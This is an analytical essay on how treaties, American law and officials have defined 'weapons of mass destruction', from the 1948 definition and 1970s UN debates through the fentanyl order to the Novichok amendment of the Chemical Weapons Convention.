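But the Western alternative depended on governments acting quickly once they had identified a weapon, and the one serious attempt failed. Both superpowers agreed that weapons which scatter radioactive material were a suitable subject for a separate treaty. They reported in the spring of 1978 that they were close to a joint proposal, and presented one in 1979. The Geneva forum discussed it for years but never adopted a treaty. Governments would probably have found it even harder to ban a weapon that one of them valued, since no army had deployed this one and both superpowers wanted to prohibit it.

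### Both views in one resolution

The General Assembly adopted both positions in December 1977, in Resolution 32/84. In part A, which the Soviet Union and its allies sponsored, it asked the Geneva negotiators to draft a general agreement on new types of weapons and, "when necessary", specific agreements. In part B, which came mainly from Western governments, it reaffirmed the 1948 definition word for word, urged states not to develop weapons of mass destruction using new scientific principles, and asked the negotiators to consider a treaty on any specific weapon "which may be identified". The UN General Assembly's *Prohibition of the Development and Manufacture of New Types of Weapons* (1977) contains the text of both parts and the committee votes.

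The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, had approved part A by 87 votes to none and part B by 80 to none. The United States and Britain abstained on part A, and the Soviet Union abstained on part B. Fifty-three countries, including India, Mexico, Pakistan and Finland, voted for both. On 12 December the full General Assembly adopted part A by 110 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions, and part B by 102 votes to 1, with 28 abstentions.

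Countries could consistently vote for both a general ban and bans on specific weapons, so the resolution did little to settle the argument. At the Assembly's special session on disarmament in 1978, drafters again put both approaches into one paragraph. A United Nations draft has the call for a general agreement in square brackets, which mark words diplomats have not agreed on. That spring the Soviet Union had also proposed a group of government experts to work out which weapons should go on the first list under a general treaty. The United States opposed the proposal on the last day of the committee's session.

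The two sides also disagreed about the status of the 1948 text. Bulgaria argued that it was only "an illustrative list" and no use as a treaty definition. Italy thought its criteria were suitable for recognising a new type, and Sweden read it as already including any future weapon with the destructive capability of those listed. Sweden had the better reading, at least of the open clause, which states a criterion as well as giving examples. But Bulgaria was right that a criterion would be a poor basis for a legal ban without a unit of measurement or anyone to decide whether a weapon meets it.

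### The weapons that delegates suggested

Delegates did raise particular weapons between 1976 and 1978. Most of them could not have lengthened the list.

| Weapon or technology | Why it didn't clearly add a new type |
|---|---|
| Devices that scatter radioactive material | The 1948 list already named them |
| The neutron bomb | It is an atomic explosive weapon |
| Germs altered by genetic engineering | They are biological weapons |
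| Cruise missiles and "air-cosmic delivery vehicles" | The destruction depends on what they carry |
| Infrasound, electromagnetic radiation, particle beams and lasers | Nobody had shown that they could cause comparable destruction |

In 1977, a delegate told the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament that "air-cosmic" vehicles should count as a new weapon of mass destruction. The delegate also thought that negotiators should concentrate on examples and not let the difficulty of a precise definition delay them. Examples are a reasonable way to start a negotiation, but without some agreement on the definition, nobody could tell whether a fast vehicle was a weapon of mass destruction in itself or only when it carried a nuclear warhead.

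Only the last row of the table contains anything that might have needed the open clause. A ban on laser weapons had at least one supporter at the 1978 special session, where a United Nations paper of amendments included a bracketed call for immediate talks on one. A Canadian delegate told the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament in 1977 that states should, if possible, ban new weapons before developing them, but that the talks so far did not seem to show any on the way. The British thought that candidates outside the existing categories would need many years of research. Decades later, the sceptics have so far been right about these four candidates. Armies use lasers against drones and electromagnetic weapons against electronics, but nobody has used either to kill people on the scale of a large gas attack.

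### Legal rule, deadlock or lack of need

Lawyers might explain the unused clause through *ejusdem generis* (Latin for "of the same kind"), the rule that general words following a list cover only things like those on the list. A 1919 American law against moving stolen vehicles between states listed cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane fits that description, but in *McBoyle v. United States* (1931) the Supreme Court refused to apply the law to a stolen one because the justices thought the wording called to mind vehicles that travel on land.

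A lawyer could read the 1948 definition the same way. The named weapons kill by nuclear explosion, radiation, poison or disease, so a weapon that killed by sound would not be of the same kind, however many people died.

This reading has a serious weakness, because courts use *ejusdem generis* to work out what the items on a list have in common when the drafters have not said, and the commission did say, by requiring a comparable destructive effect. In a 1985 legal thesis quoted in *weapon of mass destruction / WMD /conventional weapon*, Jiefang Huang took the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" in the Outer Space Treaty to depend on a weapon's effect, even if the weapon was conventional. Part B of Resolution 32/84 is stronger evidence because governments voted for it. In its preamble, the Assembly recognised that new weapons might use scientific principles "other than those used in the weapons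 named in the 1948 definition", which would make little sense if the clause covered only new versions of the named types. *Ejusdem generis* may describe how some officials instinctively think about the list, but it probably did little to keep weapons off it.

Political deadlock is a better explanation, though it explains the missing treaty more than the unchanged list. The Geneva forum works by consensus, so the United States could block an expert group that the Soviet Union and several others wanted. But the General Assembly votes by majority, and it could have declared at any time that, say, particle beams met the 1948 criterion. Such a declaration would have been non-binding, like the definition itself.

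Winning that argument would also have achieved little. The open clause is part of a definition, so bringing a weapon under it would not have banned the weapon in general. The main legal effect would have been to keep the weapon out of orbit and off the seabed, and only if the parties to those treaties accepted the classification. A government that wanted to abolish the weapon would still have needed a separate treaty, so it might as well have started there and avoided a dispute about whether the weapon was as destructive as an atomic bomb.

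The simplest explanation is that there was nothing to add. The most destructive invention after 1948 was the hydrogen bomb, which the United States first tested in 1952, and it was already on the list as an atomic explosive weapon. Genetic engineering could make germs more dangerous, but they would still be biological weapons. The commission had chosen types broad enough to cover a great deal of new technology without an open clause. Nobody had measured an effect close to that of a large chemical attack for any of the candidates of the 1970s, so the unchanged list is weak evidence of drift.

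Governments have continued to support a ban on new types of weapons of mass destruction in general terms, which is easy because a ban that names no weapon doesn't require any government to give anything up. Belarus has sponsored a General Assembly resolution against new types since 1996. The First Committee approved it by 173 votes to 3 in 2017, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Belarus' *Belarusian Resolution is adopted by the UN GA First Committee* (2017). BelTA's *UNGA adopts Belarus-initiated resolution to prohibit development of new types of weapons* (2020) reported that the committee approved it again three years later. In 2026 the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Belarus told the Conference on Disarmament that a ban on new types was still among its priorities and that it would submit its "traditional" resolution at the next Assembly session.

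### Would a drone swarm count?

Autonomous weapons are a harder case than the beams and sound waves of the 1970s because the parts already exist. In 2020 the analyst Zachary Kallenborn argued that swarms of armed drones that choose their own targets should count as weapons of mass destruction. He cited how many people they could kill and how hard it is to make them spare civilians.

If trials showed that 10,000 such drones, released together, could kill 5,000 people in a city in one afternoon, a government's choice among the earlier tests would determine whether the clause covered them.

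| Test | Would the swarm count? |
|---|---|
| 1948 clause, compared with a large gas attack | Yes, if the swarm is one weapon |
| 1948 clause, compared with the atomic bomb | No |
| Soviet draft of 1977 | Arguably |
| Weapons using new scientific principles, as in part B of Resolution 32/84 | Probably not |
| 1948 clause, limited by *ejusdem generis* | No |

The first answer depends on an old question about whether many weapons used together count as one. One drone might kill one person, just as one bomber with incendiaries could not burn down a city. A swarm is more like a single weapon than a fleet of bombers is if its drones share information and divide up targets among themselves, but a government that owned one could still insist that it had 10,000 small conventional weapons.

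The fourth answer shows how much the discussion narrowed in the 1970s. The 1948 clause requires a comparable effect and does not mention scientific principles. Drones use motors, cameras, explosives and software, none of which relies on a new principle, so a government looking only for new physics could miss a very destructive combination of ordinary parts. India's delegation raised this problem in 1978, arguing that a ban on weapons based on new scientific principles would be meaningless if states could still develop new ones from existing knowledge. The Soviet draft partly met the objection by covering known principles that nobody had yet applied, "severally or jointly", to weapons of mass destruction.

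Governments have mainly discussed autonomous weapons elsewhere, in meetings held since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty for restricting particular weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. There they can negotiate limits on autonomous weapons without first deciding how many deaths would make them comparable to gas or an atomic bomb. The word "conventional" in the treaty's title doesn't rule out that a swarm could be a weapon of mass destruction.

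A general-purpose AI model fits the clause less well than a swarm does. If someone used a model to design a nerve agent, the agent would already be on the list as a lethal chemical weapon, but the model would still be software that other people use to write letters or fix code. The older word "adaptable" wouldn't solve this, because the leaders in 1945 applied it to "major weapons". Both definitions classify weapons by how much destruction they could cause, but a model may be most dangerous when it helps someone make a weapon.

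## How American officials have used tests of "mass" effect

While diplomats in Geneva left the 1948 list unchanged, American officials kept writing their own definitions. By 2006 Carus had found more than 40 definitions of "weapons of mass destruction". *Farewell to WMD* (Enemark, 2011) reports that nearly all of them fall into five groups. The narrowest covers only nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and wider ones add radiological weapons, high explosives or even cyber attacks. One group covers any weapon, whatever its type, that causes massive destruction or kills large numbers of people, which is a capacity test much like the one of 1945. American officials have appealed to effect both to keep weapons out of the category and to add new things to it.

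### Small nuclear weapons in orbit

By October 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in principle that neither should station weapons of mass destruction in orbit. On 8 October senior American officials met to discuss the form and wording of an arrangement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, preferred the term "weapons of mass destruction" to "nuclear weapons". The 1948 definition made this the wider term, because it covers chemical and biological weapons as well as atomic ones, but the Chiefs hoped to use it more narrowly. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals*, General Hamlett explained that they had wanted to keep the right to put small nuclear weapons in orbit. If "mass" referred to the amount of destruction, a small enough warhead might not count as a weapon of mass destruction.

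The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting suggests that someone in the Defense Department wanted to allow nuclear anti-satellite weapons. This had some logic, because a warhead that destroys a satellite in space may kill nobody. But Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, doubted that anyone could write a definition that excluded some nuclear weapons. He could not see how such a definition would distinguish between hitting a city with 20 small missiles and hitting it with one large one.

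Wiesner also objected that an exception for small nuclear weapons would remove the main check on cheating. The arrangement would include no inspections, but few objects would be in orbit, so a sudden appearance of 100 to 500 would be a reason to worry. If the ban allowed large numbers of defensive satellites with small nuclear weapons, that warning would disappear, and large weapons would be harder to detect.

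Paul Nitze, speaking for the Defense Department, admitted that nobody had a clear idea why the interpretation needed to stay open, but he saw no reason to give up other weapons when the main concern was mass destruction. Secretary of State Dean Rusk replied that people would generally understand the term to include all nuclear weapons. He thought the government had better not enter the arrangement if it would answer "anything but 'yes'" when asked whether it did. Hamlett agreed. The State Department's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8* gives the conclusion that the term had to include every nuclear weapon, and that the United States could accept a specific reference to nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union preferred one.

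Nine days later, the General Assembly adopted a resolution that referred to "nuclear weapons or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction", as did the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Nobody could now argue that a nuclear weapon was too small to count. Rusk had won just by pointing out how other governments would read "weapons of mass destruction", without calculating how much a small warhead could destroy.

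### Grenades and pipe bombs

In 1994 Congress made it a federal crime to use a weapon of mass destruction, or to attempt or conspire to use one. The penalty can be life imprisonment, or death if the crime kills someone. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* now has four parts:

- any "destructive device", as the firearms laws define it
- any weapon designed or intended to kill or seriously injure through toxic chemicals
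- any weapon involving a biological agent or toxin
- any weapon designed to release radiation at a level dangerous to human life

None of the categories in American criminal law's definition of a weapon of mass destruction requires mass destruction. A chemical weapon meant for a single victim qualifies. So does a pipe bomb, because the definition includes any "destructive device", a term from the gun regulations that covers bombs, grenades and mines of any size. The term also covers missiles with more than a quarter of an ounce (about seven grams) of explosive and rockets with more than four ounces of propellant.

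Prosecutors have applied the definition broadly. Seven months after Congress passed the law, Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb made largely of fertiliser, and a jury later convicted him under it. Enemark also lists the case of Richard Reid, who tried to set off a bomb in his shoe, and cases involving pipe bombs and an attempted car bombing in Times Square. Most people would probably call the Oklahoma City attack mass destruction, but few would use the term for a pipe bomb.

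Congress also narrowed the law in 1998, when it created a separate offence for chemical weapons, excluded them from this one and changed the heading to "certain weapons of mass destruction". Until Congress reversed the change in 2004, a prosecutor could use the section against someone who threw a grenade but not against someone who released nerve gas. The gap had little practical importance because the gas attacker still faced prosecution under the other law. But it suggests that legislators cared more about dividing up offences than about whether the label described the weapons.

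Congress defined the phrase differently because it had a different purpose. The 1948 commission was dividing work between two disarmament bodies, while Congress wanted severe penalties for terrorists. A criminal statute can use a broad definition more safely than a treaty can, because prosecutors also have to prove what the accused did and a judge can adjust the sentence. But the American government now had two official meanings for the same phrase.

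### High explosives at the Pentagon

In 1998 the Pentagon added a statement to its definition of weapons of mass destruction that they could include high explosives. The definition covered weapons "capable of a high order of destruction" or of being used in a way that would destroy large numbers of people. Truck bombs had recently killed 168 people in Oklahoma City and 19 American airmen at the Khobar Towers barracks in Saudi Arabia. The change made sense as a description of the threat, because a soldier guarding a barracks had more reason to fear a truck bomb than a nerve-gas attack.

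The definition made less sense as a way of assigning work. In January 2005 the Pentagon gave Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, the lead in coordinating the military's efforts to combat weapons of mass destruction. Read literally, the definition would have extended those efforts to large roadside bombs in Iraq and any foreign army's heavy conventional bombs. It would also have covered the Air Force's own large bombs. The 1948 commission had run into much the same problem when it tried to keep bombers within its jurisdiction.

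In 2009 the Pentagon again removed high explosives from its definition of WMD. The new definition covered CBRN weapons "capable of a high order of destruction or causing mass casualties". A weapon now had to be both of a listed type and capable of enough harm. This excluded truck bombs, but it left open how to treat a listed weapon that could not kill many people.

In 2006, two Republican members of Congress announced that American forces in Iraq had found about 500 old shells containing degraded mustard gas or sarin, and said that these were weapons of mass destruction. Defense officials replied that the shells were not in usable condition and were not the weapons the country had gone to war over. The shells clearly counted as weapons of mass destruction by type, but probably not by effect, since few of them could have killed more people than an ordinary artillery shell. A strict reading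 of the 2009 definition favours the officials, but it doesn't settle the matter because nobody had set a number for "mass casualties".

### The fentanyl order

On 15 December 2025 President Donald Trump designated illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, and its main chemical ingredients as weapons of mass destruction. His argument was about the drug's effect. In the White House's *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), he called it "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic" and cited hundreds of thousands of American overdose deaths. He also said that "no bomb does what this is doing", according to FDD's *Trump Signs Executive Order Designating Fentanyl a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025). In *Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), Terrance Cole, the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration, likewise described a "mass-casualty threat, not a routine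 narcotics case".

One of the order's two arguments is that somebody could use fentanyl in a large terrorist attack. This is plausible, because Russian forces pumped an aerosol of related drugs into a Moscow theatre in 2002 to end a siege, and more than 100 hostages died. But the designation wasn't needed to cover such an aerosol. It would already be a lethal chemical weapon under the 1948 definition, and the criminal statute covers any weapon designed or intended to kill through toxic chemicals.

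The other argument is that fentanyl has already killed on a massive scale. Those deaths occurred one user at a time over many years, and dealers generally want their customers to survive and keep buying. If a cumulative death toll were enough, cigarettes would also qualify, since they kill more Americans each year than fentanyl does. Enemark noted in 2011 that people had already called cigarettes weapons of mass destruction, but only rhetorically.

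Trump's figure for the lethal dose is also a poor guide to what fentanyl could do as a weapon. A kilogram contains 500,000 lethal doses of two milligrams each, but to kill that many people an attacker would have to get each dose into a different person. Enemark points out that armies in the First World War used more than a ton of gas on average for each soldier they killed with it, although a ton contained many lethal doses.

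The order also applies its own test inconsistently. It defines "illicit fentanyl" by whether someone makes, distributes or holds the drug in violation of narcotics law. The definition excludes a hospital's supply, which is chemically the same and could kill as many people. This exception is sensible because doctors need fentanyl to treat severe pain, but it means that legal status determines what the designation covers, while the death toll mainly serves as the reason for it.

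The order cannot amend the criminal statute, and a typical dealer would still be hard to prosecute for using a weapon of mass destruction. The order's practical effect comes from its instructions to agencies. Trump told the attorney general to seek tougher sentences and the homeland security secretary to use intelligence on weapons of mass destruction against smugglers. He also asked the Pentagon and the Justice Department to decide whether the threat justified military help under a law on emergencies involving such weapons.

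Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl ‘Weapon of Mass Destruction’* (2025) warned that the label could lead to more militarised law enforcement and abusive military action. The United States was already attacking boats that it accused of carrying drugs from Venezuela. An expert interviewed by PolitiFact thought that the label could provide a "political hook for military action", but that it hardly seemed necessary because presidents already claimed very broad powers to use force. On that view, the label was more useful for winning public support than for changing the law.

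Trump's inclusion of fentanyl is a clearer case of widening the term than the criminal statute. No earlier list mentioned fentanyl, and he included it by appealing to the general idea of mass death. He did not cite the 1948 definition or compare fentanyl with any weapon it lists.

### Listed weapons and actual deaths

Officials would have less room to widen or narrow the category if they agreed on how much harm counts as "mass". Analysts have proposed cut-offs of 25, 100 and 1,000 casualties. Any of these would be easier to apply than Lindsay's comparison with plagues and earthquakes, but would produce a very different list from the one adopted in 1948.

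If only deaths count, the Oklahoma City bomb passes the two lower cut-offs. The 2001 anthrax letters, a biological attack, killed five people, and the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, a chemical one, killed 13, so both fail all three. The results change again if injuries count. In 1984 a religious cult in Oregon contaminated salad bars with salmonella, and the attack killed no one but made 751 people ill, enough to pass the cut-off of 100 casualties and come fairly close to 1,000.

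Wartime bombing fits the list even less well. Enemark gives estimates of 25,000 deaths from two days of raids on Dresden and around 50,000 from a week of bombing in Hamburg. In March 1945, American incendiary bombs killed an estimated 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night, more than the 68,000 he gives for the atomic bomb at Hiroshima, though other estimates for Hiroshima are higher. Gas caused less than one per cent of battle deaths in the First World War. Only two or three per cent of the soldiers gassed on the Western Front died, and wounds from conventional weapons were up to 12 times more likely to kill.

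The comparison between Tokyo and Hiroshima again depends on whether one measures the whole attack or a single weapon. About 280 bombers attacked Tokyo, each killing roughly 360 people on average, while one bomber destroyed Hiroshima with one bomb. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky explained in *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'* why this difference matters for defence. He recalled that British defences shot down about one in ten attacking German aircraft in the Second World War. After ten sorties a German unit had lost about two-thirds of its planes, and London was still standing. The same defence would be useless against large nuclear weapons, because a single bomber that got through could destroy most of the city.

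Panofsky's argument is a good reason to treat nuclear weapons differently from fleets of bombers, even if the two have killed similar numbers of people. It doesn't help explain why gas is on the list, since masks and protective clothing can protect soldiers from it.

### Estimates and the Mass Destruction Index

Past attacks are an unreliable guide to what a weapon could do. The sarin attack in Tokyo might have killed far more people if Aum Shinrikyo, the cult responsible, had made a purer batch. In 1993 the cult had sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop, but it used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody died. A capacity test therefore has to rely partly on predictions. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science, published influential predictions for attacks on a city the size of Washington, with 3,000 to 10,000 unprotected people per square kilometre.

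| Attack | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| Missile carrying 300 kg of sarin | 60 to 200 |
| Missile carrying 30 kg of anthrax spores | 30,000 to 100,000 |
| 12.5-kiloton atomic bomb | 23,000 to 80,000 |
| One-megaton hydrogen bomb | 570,000 to 1.9 million |
| Aircraft spraying 1,000 kg of sarin | 300 to 8,000 |
| Aircraft spraying 100 kg of anthrax spores | 130,000 to 3 million |

(Enemark prints the atomic bomb's yield as 125 kilotons, but he also calls it "Hiroshima-size", which fits 12.5.)

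All of these weapons are on the 1948 list, yet the estimates range from 60 deaths to 3 million. The sarin missile would kill about as many people as McVeigh's truck bomb did. Anthrax sprayed in ideal weather could kill more people than a hydrogen bomb, and OTA concluded that biological weapons could, pound for pound, be deadlier than nuclear ones.

Enemark objected that OTA had no data from real attacks and had admitted to using "somewhat arbitrary assumptions". In the first four rows, the higher figure is about three and a third times the lower one, which is also the ratio between the two population densities. These ranges therefore reflect only the difference in population density, not OTA's uncertainty about the weapon itself, which must have been large for anthrax. The best evidence came from an accidental leak at a Soviet military plant in 1979, which killed around 70 people, and an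 accident is weak evidence of what a deliberate attack could do.

Even so, rough estimates are better than none when there is so little experience to go on. The World Health Organization estimated in 1970 that 50 kilograms of anthrax released over a city of five million could kill 100,000 people without treatment. Its figure and OTA's both suggest that a well-executed anthrax attack could be catastrophic. But officials setting a threshold by effect would first have to make assumptions about the weather, the method of delivery and the amount of medical care, and those assumptions could matter more than which disease the attacker used.

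Another proposal, the Mass Destruction Index, divides the casualties from an attack by the area of the target. It is meant to show how intensely a weapon destroys rather than how large the whole attack was. The people who proposed it distrusted it, and a rough calculation using deaths alone shows one good reason for their distrust.

| Attack | Deaths | Approximate area | Deaths per square kilometre |
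|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine gas at Ypres, 1915 | 1,000 to 5,000 | 6 sq km | 170 to 830 |
| Firebombing of Tokyo, 1945 | 100,000 | 41 sq km | 2,400 |
| Atomic bombing of Hiroshima, 1945 | 68,000 | 12 sq km | 5,700 |
| Suicide bombing at the Dolphin Club in Tel Aviv, 2001 | 21 | 0.001 sq km | 21,000 |
| World Trade Center, 2001 | 2,750 | 0.065 sq km | 42,000 |

The areas are approximate, especially for the nightclub, but the nightclub bombing would outrank Hiroshima as long as the target was smaller than about half a football pitch. The calculation gives a higher score to attacks that kill people standing close together. The score also depends on where one draws the target's boundary. Counting only the ground beneath the two towers, instead of the whole World Trade Center site, would multiply the score for that attack by about eight.

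Dividing deaths by area also leaves out much of what people mean by "mass", because it can give an atomic bomb and a hydrogen bomb the same score. In the OTA's scenario, the hydrogen bomb kills about 24 times as many people as the atomic bomb because it kills everyone across an area about 24 times as large. The score for each bomb is therefore just the population density.

### Should officials keep the term?

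Panofsky thought that grouping nuclear, biological and chemical weapons together was misleading and made all three harder to control. Chemical weapons are many orders of magnitude less lethal than nuclear weapons per unit of weight, so he suggested calling chemical weapons "weapons of indiscriminate destruction" or "weapons of terror". The United States had given up chemical and biological weapons and could not retaliate in kind, so it was tempting to threaten a nuclear response to a gas attack. He worried that such threats could encourage other countries to want nuclear weapons.

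Enemark wanted to abandon the term for similar reasons, arguing that it exaggerates the danger of chemical weapons, misrepresents biological ones and distracts from the much greater danger of nuclear war. Joseph Cirincione, then a weapons expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, saw this effect in the debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American officials used the same phrase for the possibility that Iraq still had some anthrax shells and the far less likely possibility that it had a nuclear bomb. Listeners could easily accept evidence of the shells as evidence of a bomb.

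Other scholars have focused more on why officials choose a particular definition. Michelle Bentley argued in 2013 that politicians deliberately defined the term to suit their aims throughout the Cold War, and that it was a mistake to treat the 1948 text as its one true meaning. Ido Oren and Ty Solomon argued in 2015 that President George W. Bush's administration made Iraq seem an urgent threat partly by repeating the phrase until journalists and the public repeated it too. The phrase's ambiguity helped, because people could repeat it without agreeing on which weapons they meant.

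The Joint Chiefs' request in 1963 fits Bentley's account well, since they chose the term because it might provide a loophole. But the request failed because Rusk and his colleagues believed that other governments already had a settled understanding of the term. That supports Carus, who replies to the critics that the 1948 definition is clear and that treaties depend on it. The United States has promised not to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the seabed, and it would still need to know what that promise covers if it dropped the term.

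Carus overstates how clear the definition is at the edges, where crop diseases and drone swarms are hard to classify. But it makes the weapons that governments actually own quick to classify, which none of the casualty measures does. The critics have the better case when officials are assessing threats, because an intelligence report on "Iraqi weapons of mass destruction" is less useful than one on whether Iraq has nerve gas, anthrax or a nuclear bomb.

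Panofsky and Enemark wanted governments to treat nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as separate problems. This would split the list into three narrower categories, each still defined by type, so they also were not proposing to replace it with a test of mass effect. Governments had already gone a long way towards separating the categories by negotiating individual treaties on biological and chemical weapons, whose prohibitions apply whether or not a particular weapon could cause mass destruction.

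## How the chemical and biological weapons treaties join a general rule to lists

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 both use general terms to define what they ban, and governments still apply those terms to things that are not on any list. This is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a general test must eventually turn into a list. The chemical treaty is the better comparison because it also has a long list, which its drafters kept separate from the definition.

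The biological treaty came into force in March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an introduction by the UN disarmament office (UNODA). States that join it promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, which include preventing disease and protecting people against it. Lawyers call this kind of wording the general purpose criterion. It covers every toxic chemical or biological agent, including ones nobody has discovered yet, unless the holder has a permitted purpose.

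The words about types and quantities matter because it is easy to lie about a purpose. A vaccine laboratory can explain a few vials of anthrax bacteria, but no vaccine programme needs tonnes of them. Outsiders can therefore challenge a stockpile because of its type or size, without having to prove what its owner intended. Article I also covers germs that destroy wheat, since it doesn't require a biological agent to harm people. The 1948 definition left that case unclear.

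The chemical treaty takes the same approach. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out its inspections. Article II, as the OPCW prints it, counts toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". There are four groups of permitted purposes:

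- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity
- law enforcement, including riot control

A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on living things "can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals". This is a capacity test, but it excludes very little, since even caffeine can kill at a high enough dose. Whether a chemical is prohibited therefore depends almost entirely on why someone holds it. In *What is a chemical weapon?*, a 2018 post on the blog The Trench, the arms control scholar Jean Pascal Zanders explained that every toxic chemical is prohibited unless it is held for a permitted purpose.

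Both treaties treat equipment more narrowly. A munition or device counts as a chemical weapon only if it is "specifically designed" to do harm with toxic chemicals, and the biological treaty has a similar condition. If someone filled an ordinary Heron 1 crop-spraying drone with nerve agent and flew it over a crowd, the nerve agent would be a chemical weapon, but the drone probably would not. The narrower rule for equipment seems sensible because people could adapt a huge number of tanks, pumps and sprayers to spread poison, and the ban on the poison already covers the attack.

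### What the schedules are for

An annex to the chemical treaty lists, in three schedules, chemicals and families of chemicals that governments have to declare and open to inspection. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) describes Schedule 1 as chemicals with few or no known uses except as weapons or ingredients for weapons. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that also have considerable peaceful uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses widely. Schedule 1 carries the strictest duties, although a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine doesn't have to declare its work.

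According to the treaty's *Annex on Chemicals*, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons" (OPCW, 2019). The 1948 definition would have benefited from a similar sentence. Even the criteria for Schedule 1 are fairly general. States should consider whether anyone has made or used a chemical as a weapon, or whether it has a high potential for such use.

Chlorine shows how the rule and the list apply to the same substance. If a water company keeps several tonnes of it to disinfect drinking water, the chlorine is not a chemical weapon, because the purpose is peaceful and the amount fits that purpose. The company doesn't have to declare it either, because chlorine isn't on any schedule. If soldiers drop a cylinder of the same chlorine on a town, that cylinder is a chemical weapon.

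Zanders gave two reasons why chlorine isn't on the list. The world produces more than 55 million tonnes a year, far too much to inspect, and none of the negotiators expected anyone to use it as a weapon again after the First World War. They were wrong, but the general rule covers chlorine when it is used as a weapon, so its absence from the list did not affect the OPCW's 2023 finding on the Syrian town of Douma. Investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on the town in 2018, killing 43 people.

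Like the 1948 commission, the OPCW needs a list for practical reasons. Its inspectors can't visit every site that holds something poisonous, and factory managers have to know in advance whether to file a declaration. The schedules provide that list, so nobody has had to narrow the definition to make the treaty workable. In Kaplow's terms, the treaty has a standard for what it forbids and rules for what people must report.

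The separation isn't complete. The treaty defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, as chemicals "not listed in a Schedule", so adding one to a Schedule would also take it out of that category.

### The Novichok amendment

Novichok, Russian for "newcomer", is a name for several families of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed during the Cold War. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, those governments kept the agents out of the treaty negotiations because naming them could have exposed intelligence sources and revealed a new class of weapon to other countries. The list was therefore incomplete from the start, and officials had decent reasons for leaving it that way. The omission was also tolerable because the general rule banned the agents as weapons without naming them.

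In March 2018 someone used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but that summer Novichok from a discarded perfume bottle killed Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The attack already violated the Chemical Weapons Convention, but governments wanted Novichok agents added to Schedule 1 so that the treaty's rules on declarations and inspections would apply to them.

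*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes the negotiations. Guatemala raised a possible amendment in April 2018, and Russia suggested that OPCW staff draft one, but only a member state could formally propose it. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands did so in October, and Russia submitted a rival package the next month. The OPCW's Executive Council approved the joint proposal but rejected Russia's because members disagreed about one of its five parts. Russia then objected to the joint proposal, so both went to the annual conference of all member states. After Russia dropped the disputed part, the conference approved the joint proposal and the other four parts of Russia's package by consensus.

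| Step | Date | Months after the Salisbury attack |
|---|---|---|
| Joint proposal | October 2018 | 7 |
| Executive Council approves it | January 2019 | 10 |
| Conference approves both proposals | November 2019 | 20 |
| Changes take effect | June 2020 | 27 |
| First declarations of planned work due | October 2020 | 31 |
| First declarations of past work due | March 2021 | 36 |

This was the first change to the schedules since the treaty came into force in 1997. Fernando Arias, the head of the OPCW, told the conference that the change demonstrated "the adaptability of the convention to changing threats" (Business Recorder, *Watchdog bans UK attack poison in historic first*). Twenty-seven months was fairly quick, considering that the government accused of the attack took part in the negotiations, but it would have been far too slow if using the poison had been legal in the meantime.

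The delay mainly affected routine oversight. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) explains that from 7 June 2020 governments had to report transfers of the new Schedule 1 chemicals between countries and declare the sites that worked with them, which inspectors could then visit. The duties didn't reach backwards, and even the declaration for 2020 only had to cover work from 7 June onwards. For the treaty's first 23 years, a government laboratory could study most of these agents for protective purposes without declaring the work. (A few already fell under a broad entry in Schedule 2.)

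Costanzi and Koblentz pointed out that governments would not have to declare sites they had already dismantled. In April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where former Soviet scientists say the Novichok programme began. If the demolition was finished before June 2020, Russia would never have to declare the site under the new entries.

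The general rule required a state that owned Novichok weapons to declare and destroy them even while they were off the schedules. But that duty depends on governments admitting that they have chemical weapons, and Britain accused Russia of having hidden a Novichok development programme for many years. The schedules also require declarations from people doing legal work, which gives inspectors a reason to visit before anyone has accused the government of anything.

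In August 2020, about ten weeks after the longer list took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok-type agent that was still unlisted. Yet two of the new entries describe whole families of chemicals, and Kelle gives a partial count of about 300 billion possible molecules. Russia had objected that some of these might not be very toxic. The new entries therefore covered both too much and too little, as the drone weight limit did.

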